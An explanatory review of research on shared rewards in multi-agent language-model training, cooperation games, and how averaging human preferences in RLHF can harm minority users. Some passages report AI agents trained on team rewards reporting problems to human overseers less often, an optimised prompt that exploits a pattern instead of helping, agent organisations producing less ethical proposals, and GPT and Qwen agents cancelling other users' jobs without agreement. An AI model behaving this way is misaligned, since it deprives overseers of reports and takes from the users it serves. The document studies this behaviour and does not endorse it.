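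### Training only the lead agent

Some developers avoid the question of who deserves credit by training only one agent. *Kimi K2.5* (Moonshot AI, 2026) describes a lead agent, or orchestrator, that splits a task into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them in parallel. Training updates only the orchestrator, while the sub-agents stay frozen and their outputs are left out of the training objective. Moonshot chose this design to avoid unstable training and "credit assignment ambiguity". According to Kimi's announcement, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 steps.

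Freezing a sub-agent prevents it from learning to idle, but also from learning to be more useful. The orchestrator's reward is still somewhat ambiguous, since a bad result may come from poor instructions or from a sub-agent that failed to follow good ones. The orchestrator could also learn to do most of the work itself, leaving the sub-agents idle because they have little to do.

For some kinds of team, training only one member is not enough. In their search for contradictions, He and colleagues included a version that trained a single agent. With four agents, this team's F1 was 8.4, compared with 10.5 for the untrained team. With eight agents, the scores were 16.3 and 19.5. All the agents did the same job, so the result may not apply to an orchestrator with helpers.

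It is hard to tell how common lead-only training is in commercial systems. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) identifies Kimi as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how agents work in parallel in Codex and Claude Code, but as of May 2026 they had not disclosed in their public documents whether they train that coordination.

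### Contribution and burden

These experiments mostly measure whether the team got the right answer and, less often, how much each agent contributed. They do not compare the work each agent had to do with what it received. Of the 84 papers and systems in the survey, 23 have a training signal for each agent and only 2 have one for each message, but these categories describe where credit goes rather than who benefits.

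For most of these teams, it is reasonable to leave out the burden on each agent. The two agents that Zhang and colleagues trained are the same network given different instructions, and one owner pays for both. An idle reasoning agent wastes computation and lowers accuracy, but its partner is no worse off for doing more of the work.

That changes if different companies supply the agents and each pays for its own computation. Paying the companies by Shapley credit would not divide the money fairly, for the same reason as with the two interchangeable cleaners. Companies whose agents found the same contradiction would split one fee, no matter how many documents each agent had read.

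## How does a language model trained on a collective reward treat others?

Under a shared reward, helping a teammate increases a model's own reward whenever it raises the team's score. A model trained this way could learn a general habit of helping others, or it could learn to do whatever raises its own reward. Both habits lead to the same behaviour during training, but they differ in a game where each player keeps its own winnings, because helping can then leave the helper worse off.

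### Training an organisation

Zarov and colleagues tested one model, the 120-billion-parameter Avalon-M1-Mini, in games of this kind at several points during training. The model first learned to imitate about 38,000 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. It then went through 200 steps of reinforcement learning in 147 environments, which included software projects, scientific problems, trading and games.

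Teams of up to nine agents made about four-fifths of the attempts, and single agents made the rest. Teammates shared files and a message board, and each could read everything the others had written. Every attempt had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five, so a team could earn more by working in parallel. Teams also lost reward if they hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, which added to the pressure to work as a group. Apart from this penalty, every agent learned from the team's total reward.

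### More help for teammates

Early in training, a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in about 10 per cent of team runs, rising to nearly 60 per cent by the end. In one late run on a football-betting task, a specialist noticed that the shared files contained no prediction model, asked the teammate building it how the work was going, and offered to help.

Longer runs explain some of the increase, because a run counts if it contains even one offer. If a two-hour run has a 10 per cent chance of containing an offer, a five-hour run with the same rate of offers has a 23 per cent chance. Most of the increase remains after allowing for this. But helping could raise the reward in these runs, so the increase doesn't show that the model would help anyone when doing so lowered its own reward.

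Coding work also became more concentrated. In projects that built software from scratch, the share of opening plans that divided the coding by component fell from 71 to 36 per cent. The share in which one agent wrote the main code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22 to 49 per cent. These jobs had no private payoff, so an agent lost nothing by taking one rather than another, unlike an agent that cleaned in the orchard.

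### Games outside training

Zarov and colleagues then had groups of copies of the model play games it had not been trained on. The earliest results they report are from step 50.

| Game | Measure | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, no punishment | Share of tokens given | About 50% | 81%, then 31% | 50–53% |
| Public goods, with punishment | Share of tokens given | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |
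| Stag hunt | Share choosing the stag | 98% | Declining | 56% |
| Contest between two teams | Share of tokens spent against the other team | 56% | About 2% | 10–12% |
| Shared fishery | Catch requested, relative to the sustainable quota | 1.00–1.06 | 1.00–1.06 | 1.00–1.06 |
| Crew short of air | Unnecessary deaths per run | 0.73 | 0.03–0.30 | 0.20 |

In this public-goods game, players put tokens into a pool, which grows and is then divided equally, regardless of who contributed. Giving peaked at training step 100 and collapsed by step 150. After that, the agents still began generously but gave less as the game went on. From step 150 onwards, nobody gave anything in the final round in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 23 per cent at step 100. Average giving at step 200 was about the same as at step 50, so whether training made the model less generous depends on which checkpoints are compared.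 When players could punish one another, giving stayed high throughout.

The stag hunt tests trust among eight players. Each can choose hare, which guarantees 4 tokens, or stag, which pays more but only if at least six players choose it. Early groups succeeded in almost every round, but late groups in only about half. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often over time, but they did not use more explicitly self-interested language.

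Caution can be a reasonable response to other cautious players. Suppose each of the other seven players independently chooses stag 56 per cent of the time. The chance that at least five of them choose it is about 34 per cent, so stag is worth the risk only if its reward is at least about three times that of hare. A small loss of trust can therefore grow as each agent reacts to the others' caution.

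The caution may also have come from another part of the training. In environments with long-term goals such as building wealth, Zarov and colleagues used an objective designed to make the agents more averse to risk. If that risk aversion carried over to the stag hunt, the shared reward may have contributed little to the decline.

In the contest between teams, agents became much less hostile but not much more generous. The share of tokens they kept rose from 20 per cent early on to between 47 and 58 per cent, and they also gave more to their own team. They never gave more than 1 per cent to a pool that benefited all eight players.

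The game about a crew short of air comes closest to testing how agents share a burden. Two of eight agents must leave, and die, so that the other six have enough air. Some crews drew lots, which gives everyone an equal chance, as in Diamond's coin toss. But agents chosen by lot could refuse, so the burden fell on whoever was willing. Those chosen complied 61 per cent of the time at step 50, 77 per cent at step 170 and 68 per cent at step 200. In two of the 30 runs at step 200, most of those chosen refused, nobody else volunteered and the air ran out.

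Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation became more conditional. Agents still cooperated when other players could enforce it or when it brought a benefit within the episode, but they cooperated less when it depended on trust. In separate tests, agents continued to refuse harmful actions but reported problems to human overseers much less often in two of three scenarios.

### Limits of the Avalon-M1 results

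The results come from one training run of one model. Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same environments for comparison, and they did not train a team on individual rewards. The changes could therefore come from the shared reward, the choice of tasks or reinforcement learning in general. The reported game results begin at step 50, so they don't show how the model behaved before reinforcement learning. Giving fell by 50 percentage points in 50 steps and later partly recovered, so a test of only the final model would have missed most of this change.

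No agent in the games has to divide goods among particular individuals. Giving to a common pool shows how much an agent will sacrifice, but not whether it would leave one teammate with nothing. An ultimatum game tests division more directly, because one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, while people offer about 40 per cent on average. There is no comparable result for Avalon-M1.

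### Sharing information under two rewards

In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) compared a team reward with individual rewards. In one task, four copies of a small language model each received a private number. The team succeeded if any member submitted all four numbers in ascending order. Every agent benefited from that success under the team reward, but under individual rewards an agent benefited only if its own list was correct.

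Teams trained on the shared reward succeeded 93 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for teams trained on individual rewards. Under individual rewards, agents increasingly read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. This is free-riding in the strict sense, because sending a number slightly disadvantages the sender and helps only its teammates.

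Under the shared reward, the agents also split the work of communicating more evenly. Each agent sent its number to everyone about once, whereas under individual rewards a few agents sent most of the messages. The task itself favoured an even split because the team needed every member's number, just as it took all three lifters to lift the crate in the earlier example.

In a second task, agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. The two rewards produced no significant difference in success. Even agents rewarded separately could benefit from exchanging information, because teammates' reports helped each agent earn its own reward. The shared reward made a difference only where agents gained nothing themselves by helping.

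This is good evidence that the reward can change how agents treat their teammates, although it comes from small models with one training run per condition. Jha and colleagues tested the agents on new problems and in larger teams, but always in the kind of task the agents had trained on. The result therefore doesn't show whether agents that learned to share numbers would be generous in a different game.

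### Paying to protect another agent

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game based on Holmström's problem of costly effort that others cannot observe. An agent can do its own job for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and pay a fee to uncover a danger facing another agent. In one two-agent version, scripted partners made the team succeed if the agent checked for the danger and fail if it did not.

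Checking raises the agent's own payoff only if its share of the team's reward is greater than 0.35 plus the fee. With a fee of 0.10, the threshold is 0.45. Checking was always better for the team, but GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just below the threshold and always checked when it was just above.

Other models gave up reward more often. When checking lowered their own payoff, Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46 per cent of decisions and Fable 5 in 98 per cent. Both could calculate the payoffs correctly, and their explanations sometimes put the other agent's safety first.

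None of these models had been trained on a team reward for this experiment, yet they differed greatly in how willing they were to give something up to help others. Avalon-M1's behaviour could likewise have changed because it got better at pursuing a game's payoff, whatever it had learned from its reward about others. Its later checkpoints wrote about 1,100 words of reasoning per agent in the stag hunt, up from about 700, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

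Malenfant also tried to improve teams by optimising their written instructions without changing the model's weights. The score averaged rewards and costs across the agents and added a bonus for team success. Optimising for this score raised Muse Spark 1.1's team success from 22 to 100 per cent, but its rate of checking for other agents fell from 51 per cent to almost zero. The new instructions made helping unnecessary by telling agents to avoid the option with the highest listed value, which had always been the dangerous one. Removing this pattern cut success to 12.5 per cent, and reversing it cut success to zero.

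To prevent such shortcuts, Malenfant developed a method called CREDIT, which changes the dangerous option without changing what the agents can see at the start. Like a difference reward, it compares the results with and without an agent's check, and it gives credit for checking only if that improves the result in every variation. With instructions optimised this way, Muse Spark 1.1 always checked and its teams always succeeded, whether the original pattern was present, removed or reversed. A smaller model, OLMo-7B, checked 99 per cent of the time, but its teams succeeded in only 42 per cent of episodes with the original pattern, because agents often failed to pass on or use the warnings.

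### Models that never had a team reward

Avalon-M1's behaviour in the public-goods game was unusual for a language model. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of eleven models gave less by the end of the game than at the start, while seven gave more and three did not change. Punishment also had a different effect there. Giving fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishing others. The games are not identical, but the comparison makes it less likely that Avalon-M1 was simply behaving as language models usually do.

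But ordinary training can also reduce cooperation. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models at three stages: after initial training on text, after learning from examples, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. When the players could see the last forty rounds instead of the last two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point at the first stage, 8 at the second and 11 at the third.

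When forty rounds were visible, the third-stage models contributed in 31 to 42 per cent of public-goods decisions, depending on the payoffs, while the first-stage models contributed in 57 to 60 per cent. A fall in cooperation after training is therefore weak evidence against team rewards in particular.

This explanation doesn't account for all of Avalon-M1's changes. Liu and colleagues found that most of the added sensitivity to past rounds was present once the models had learned from examples, a stage that Avalon-M1 completed before its first reinforcement-learning step. In the study's closest equivalent to the stag hunt, the third-stage models still cooperated 70 to 85 per cent of the time.

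The number of past rounds an agent can see strongly affects how often some models cooperate. In a trust game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout cooperated 54 per cent of the time when it could see one past round and 10 per cent when it could see eighty. But Avalon-M1's stag hunt lasted only three rounds, so a long record of bad outcomes cannot explain the decline there.

How much a model cooperates also varies with its developer. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Anthropic's four most advanced models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5 and 6.3 per cent of the time. The developer explained more of the variation than model size did. Avalon-M1 might therefore have behaved differently if its first examples had come from a model other than GLM-5.2.

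### Learning to favour a group

Agents can also learn to favour their own group from what they see during a game. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) divided eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In the test that followed, agents could also keep points for themselves.

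Most of the favouritism came from what agents had seen in earlier rounds. The group name alone led agents to give their own side about 2 points more than the other. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models tested, the record of past rounds widened this gap by another 3.5 to 8 points. When Chen replaced the real record with one in which the groups treated each other equally, the favouritism almost disappeared. Agents favoured the other side when the record showed their own group doing so.

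An individual's behaviour could outweigh group membership. When agents had to choose between a member of their own group who had been stingy and an outsider who had been generous, eleven models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group.

Avalon-M1's treatment of a rival team is hard to interpret because favouritism can appear without a team reward and reverse when the record changes. Training may have changed the model's attitude to outsiders, or it may have changed the agents' opening moves, which the others then copied. Giving every checkpoint the same scripted opening would help distinguish these explanations.

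### Harm to people outside the team

Even without training on a team reward, teams of language models can also make choices that are worse for outsiders. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents had to write business proposals, such as how to make a bank more profitable, in situations based on US enforcement cases. In the other two, they had to write software, including a system that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

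With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. For proposals, the ethics scores mostly measured how well the advice followed Anthropic's published principles for its models. In the hospital task, they measured how many sepsis cases the system missed. Organisations produced most of the cheapest treatment systems, which also missed the most cases.

Single agents refused more proposals than the organisations did, but this explained only about 22 per cent of the difference between their ethics scores. Human raters, who judged the effects each proposal would have if carried out, also rated the organisations lower, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

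Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the organisations divided their work. An agent responsible for financial projections or web searches often considered only that job, whereas a single agent considered the whole problem. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped including them in later messages. In the software teams, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. Avalon-M1's teams reviewed one another's work more often as training went on, but this may not help outsiders much if reviewers check only whether the work meets its target.

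The problem varied between models and tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores nearly disappeared for the business proposals and the hospital system, but it did not shrink in the remaining task, a news recommender that could attract more readers by promoting false stories. The GPT models showed no consistent difference, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

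## What happens to minorities when human preferences are averaged?

A chatbot's users want different things, but its developer usually trains it on one score that combines the judgements of many raters. Like a team's total reward, this score can rise while the chatbot gets worse for some users, who are real people rather than characters in a game.

### From many raters to one score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each rater sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses one. The developer pools the choices and uses them to fit a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score. Fitting adjusts the scores until they predict the choices as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula:

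share of raters who prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If 90 per cent of raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln 9, or about 2.2. If raters split evenly, the gap is zero.

The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. This step can make the model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. Suppose the model originally gave A and B equally often. With a penalty weight of 1, the odds of its giving A become 9 to 1, which matches the raters. With a weight of 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1, and with a weight of 0.1, they become more than three billion to 1.

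Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that fitting one set of scores to many people's choices amounts to inventing a "mythical" user, whose preferences may not match those of anyone in the population.

### A correct average and a mistaken one

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms students who need the money.

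Suppose that leaving out the grants gives 90 per cent of students 1 point each and takes 5 points from each of the other 10 per cent. The average effect is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4, so a developer who knew everyone's gains and losses exactly and maximised the average would leave the grants out. The harm to the minority comes from maximising the average, not from measurement error, just as maximising a team total can lead to (6,6,1).

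Now suppose each low-income student loses 20 points. The average effect is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so leaving out the grants is worse even on average. But 90 per cent of raters still prefer the answer without them, and the gap in scores is still 2.2, because raters only choose between two answers and don't report how much they would lose.

Better information about the size of the losses would prevent the mistake when students lose 20 points, but when they lose 5, it would only confirm that the average is higher without the grants. Protecting students in the second case requires a different objective, or different answers for different students.

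Real raters are inconsistent, which reveals a little about how strongly they feel. Suppose each rater's chance of choosing the answer without grants follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the rater's own gain or loss in place of the gap in scores. A rater who gains 1 point chooses it 73 per cent of the time, one who loses 5 chooses it 0.7 per cent of the time, and one who loses 20 almost never does. Quadrupling the minority's loss from 5 to 20 therefore lowers the pooled share only from 65.9 to 65.8 per cent.

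### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a student's family income. They proved that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if it has unlimited data and every pair of answers is compared equally often. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of raters who prefer it to the alternatives.

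The Borda count is the same as majority rule when there are two answers, but with three it can protect a minority. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A is preferred to each of the others by 60 per cent of raters, for an average of 60. B is preferred to A by 40 per cent and to C by 100 per cent, for an average of 70. B wins, although most raters prefer A, and the minority avoids its last choice.

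This protection depends on the developer including C in the comparisons. Without C, A would have won. Raters who support A can also manipulate the result by pretending to prefer C to B, which lowers B's average to 40 and makes A win.

Pooled choices rank answers by average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That reasonably describes careless mistakes, but not the grants, where opinions about one answer vary widely for a reason. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so hiring more raters would not solve the problem.

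### How far the average can fall short

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained model's average utility. In the version of the example where low-income students lose 20 points, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1, mentioning the grants gives those students 1 and everyone else 0, for an average of 0.1. Leaving the grants out gives the low-income students 0 and everyone else 0.05, for an average of 0.045, so the ratio in this example is 2.2.

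Their analysis assumes that each rater chooses noisily according to their own utilities, and a number β sets how closely the choices follow those utilities. If each rater makes only one comparison, every training method will do badly on some population, with a distortion of about

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

This is 1.08 when β = 1, 2.5 when β = 5 and 5 when β = 10. It gets worse as raters become more reliable, because someone who always picks the answer they prefer reveals nothing about how much they prefer it.

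For large β, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is at least about twice this minimum. When there is a limit on how far the model can move from its original behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, or even have no upper limit for some ways of choosing which answers to compare. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the minimum. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote.

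That guarantee would not help the low-income students. Leaving out the grants wins the vote by 90 to 10, so NLHF leaves them out too. Distortion also measures only the average. When the students lose 5 points each, leaving out the grants has a distortion of 1, which is a perfect score.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model averages the preferences of different groups, weighted by how much of the feedback each group provides, and they proposed changing the objective. The reward model fits a group less well when the group's preferences are more distinctive or its share of the feedback is smaller. In a small test with film reviews, most raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The language model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but not concise ones.

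Their method sorts raters into groups, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to raise the lowest group's reward. This applies the maximin rule to users. In the college example, the chatbot would mention the grants even if low-income students made up only 1 per cent of users and stood to lose only a tenth of a point.

It is hard to tell which group is worst off because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores doesn't change the choices they predict, so which group has the lowest reward depends partly on how the developer aligns the groups' scales.

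*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) pursues a similar aim without separate reward models. Its method gives more weight during training to the groups that the model currently serves worst. In a test with the Gemma-2B model and survey answers from different countries, the method raised the weight of two groups and lowered the weight of three others. The worst group's results improved, and the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed.

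These methods have trouble with small groups. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority nearly as well as the majority only when the minority provided about 20 per cent of the data. The error in a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a model trained on one group's 100 comparisons has about ten times the error of a model trained on the full set of 10,000.

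The proposed alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, uses everyone's data to learn the features the groups share, then estimates only how much each group cares about each feature. The table shows the minority's average score in two tasks. The last row shows that score when the maximin objective uses the true preferences instead of estimates.

| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews: MaxMin | Film reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
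|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

In this version of the film task, both groups wanted concise reviews and the minority also wanted positive ones, so the majority's data helped serve the minority. In the maths task, the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted long, step-by-step ones. Sharing data helped there only while the minority was very small. At 15 per cent and above, the minority did better with its own reward model, perhaps because the shared features mostly reflected the majority. The researchers generated all these preferences with formulas, and the scores do not measure what the majority gave up.

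Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, put the fairness requirement on the reward model itself. One version, demographic parity, requires the reward model to give the same average probability to each group's chosen answers. Suppose a reward model without access to students' incomes gives probability p to the answer without grants, which the well-off students chose. It then gives 1 − p to the low-income students' choice. Parity requires these to be equal, so p must be 0.5. Both answers then get the same score, and the reward doesn't push the language model to drop the grants. A reward model with access to students' incomes can fit both groups' choices.

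In a test on US census data about employment, this constraint cut the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. But a chatbot can still serve some groups worse even if the reward model predicts every group's choices equally well. For example, the reward model could accurately predict what low-income students want, while the chatbot, which has no information about who is asking, still gives them the answer the majority prefers.

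### Does group-relative training favour majority tastes?

Group-relative training compares each answer's reward with the batch average. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) argues that this causes errors when a batch mixes users with different tastes. Suppose an easy-to-please user scores two answers 0.9 and 0.7, while a demanding user scores two answers 0.4 and 0.2. The batch average is 0.55, so the easy user's worse answer gets an advantage of +0.15 and the demanding user's better answer gets −0.15.

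If the model knows which user it is answering, most of this error averages out over many samples because the baseline hardly depends on the answer, but learning becomes noisier. Dividing by the spread of all users' pooled rewards has a more lasting effect, because users whose rewards vary little then have less influence on training.

Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested a remedy called P-GRPO in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. P-GRPO compares each reward with the mean and spread of all past rewards for similar users. They sorted about 6,000 users of a film-rating site into clusters and trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which film a user would watch next.

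| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best-served and worst-served cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group-relative training | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Separate normalisation for each cluster within a batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational Preference Learning, which infers each user's tastes | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO raised accuracy by nearly 4 points but narrowed the gap by only about 1, so the way training normalises rewards explains little of it. Variational Preference Learning was almost as accurate but nearly doubled the gap, which average accuracy alone would not have shown.

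The experiment also gives only weak evidence that ordinary training favours the majority, because the worst-served cluster need not be the smallest. Also, as Wang and colleagues define the method, each batch contains answers to one prompt for one user, so its mean doesn't mix different users' tastes. Their remedy may instead work by reducing noise and changing how much influence each user has. The gain disappeared when the researchers assigned users to clusters at random, so the remedy depends on meaningful clusters.

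### Different answers for different groups

If the college chatbot knows a student's family income, it can mention the grants only to students who might qualify. The well-off 90 per cent still gain 1 point each and nobody loses anything, so the average effect is +0.9 instead of +0.4.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) introduces a method called GLHF. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap. The method learns a mix of answers for each group from one comparison per person, then blends the mixes for all the groups a person belongs to. With enough data, it matches the best possible distortion guarantee for every listed group at once.

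They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The six groups were everybody and five groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows distortion for the worst-off group. A distortion of 1.28 means that the best fixed mix for that group would have given it 28 per cent more welfare.

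| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The two methods that ignored groups raised average welfare above what people would get from a randomly chosen coffee. But they lowered it for several groups, and the worst-off group did better with the random coffee than with either method. This is the clearest case here of training on pooled preferences raising the average while making some people worse off. The ratings came from real people, though the researchers simulated the comparisons from those ratings and chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data. Random choice did much worse in the second test because two of the six answers were wrong.

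GLHF with groups had the lowest distortion in every coffee group, so helping the worst-off group did not make another group worse off. Small groups are still a problem because, for the same accuracy, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population needs ten times as many comparisons overall as one that makes up 10 per cent.

### Which groups and which preferences count

Someone has to decide who belongs to which group. GLHF requires information about each person's groups during both training and use. Choi and colleagues use demographic labels or a model's predictions of them. A low-income student who doesn't reveal their income would still get the majority's answer, and asking everyone for such details would reduce their privacy. Wang and colleagues warn that clusters can misrepresent people, and recommend letting users see their group, change it or opt out. Even with accurate labels,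 these methods protect only a group's average, so a minority within the group can still be served poorly.

A minority's preference may also be harmful. Suppose 1 per cent of users want help harassing somebody and lose 20 points whenever the chatbot refuses. Under maximin, these users are the worst-off group, so the chatbot learns to help them. Maximising the average has the same result if the other users each gain less than about 0.2 points from the refusals. The person being harassed may not be among the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

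One of their experiments shows when strong objections deserve extra weight. Some raters in the dataset had judged how helpful answers were, and others how harmless. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the pooled choices scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. They then trained a model to predict the range of scores an answer might get, and ranked answers by a score near the bottom of that range. The rate fell to 13 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

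This rule worked because the raters who gave the lowest scores were looking for harm. It would also let a few hostile raters block harmless answers. No formula for combining preferences can distinguish these cases using only the scores, so a developer has to rule out some requests, such as help with harassment, before weighing one group's preferences against another's.

### Would it help to give everyone their own agent?

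An agent that works for one person doesn't have to average that person's wishes with anyone else's. But people's wishes can still conflict when their agents need the same resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each agent served one user. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four environments. The teams in the table could exchange messages.

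| Shared resource | What the score measures | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of changes included, compared with the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

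The fourth environment, a group food order or booking, comes closest to testing how a minority is treated. One user out of 4, 8 or 16 made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

The request often reached the agent placing the order too late. That agent had been sent the request in 94 to 99 per cent of completed team orders and bookings, but had it in context before committing in only 47 to 67 per cent. Teams followed the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when that agent had it in context, and 19 to 36 per cent when it did not. Agents also often edited the order in ways that went against the request.

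With the computing budget, the share of agents that ever acted fell as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This inactivity differs from free-riding because an idle agent left its own user's jobs undone.

About four to seven times per episode, GPT and Qwen agents took resources from other users by cancelling or shrinking their jobs without agreement, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with this interference usually produced more total value, so a developer who looked only at the total would have a reason to encourage it.

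Much of the teams' disadvantage came from poor coordination, which the researchers could often fix. When they reran failed group orders and stopped agents from checking out with unread messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 per cent of the orders, compared with 46 per cent when they reran them without that change. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from relatives raised the clinic teams to 95 per cent with Opus 5 and 92 per cent with Sonnet 5. Both figures are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator did not have those instructions.

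A coordinator also brings back the problem of weighing one user against another. The scores for the computing budget and the release queue are totals, so a coordinator can score well by dropping a user whose work has a low value.

Separate agents can fail together if they run on similar models. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads after receiving a routing tip. A warning that others might follow the tip made the agents crowd onto one road, which raised their average journey from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, so anyone relying on an agent would have been worse off.

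Personal agents did better in the negotiation game in *Choose Your Agent* (2026). Participants made the largest average gains when they could let an AI delegate bargain for them, and those who chose not to also benefited because they received better offers. The results probably differ because a trade needs both sides to agree, whereas an agent that shares a budget can use it up without asking anyone.

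## When does a good team score hide harm, and how can it be found?

As with the college chatbot, a collective score can rise while someone loses, as long as the others' total gains exceed the loss. This happens most easily when the harmed group is small. If it makes up 2 per cent of users, each member can lose up to 49 times what each other user gains before the average falls.

Sometimes one member's loss produces the others' gain, as when C cleans the river so that A and B can eat more. Training then reinforces the harm rather than just failing to correct it. If the harmed people leave or a designer drops them, the average rises again because it no longer includes them. The loss is very hard to find afterwards if the records don't show who belongs to the harmed group, or if the developer publishes only the total.

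### A total that rose because one agent failed

In Commons Harvest, a team can score higher because one member never learns to play. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of five and found that in some runs one agent collected no apples. Those teams had very high totals because having one fewer agent competing for apples made it easier to harvest without stripping the trees.

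The researchers left such runs out of their main results, as Hughes and colleagues had done. That makes sense in a study of cooperation, since a team that does well because a member is missing hasn't learned restraint. But it means the published averages can't show how often an agent ended up with nothing.

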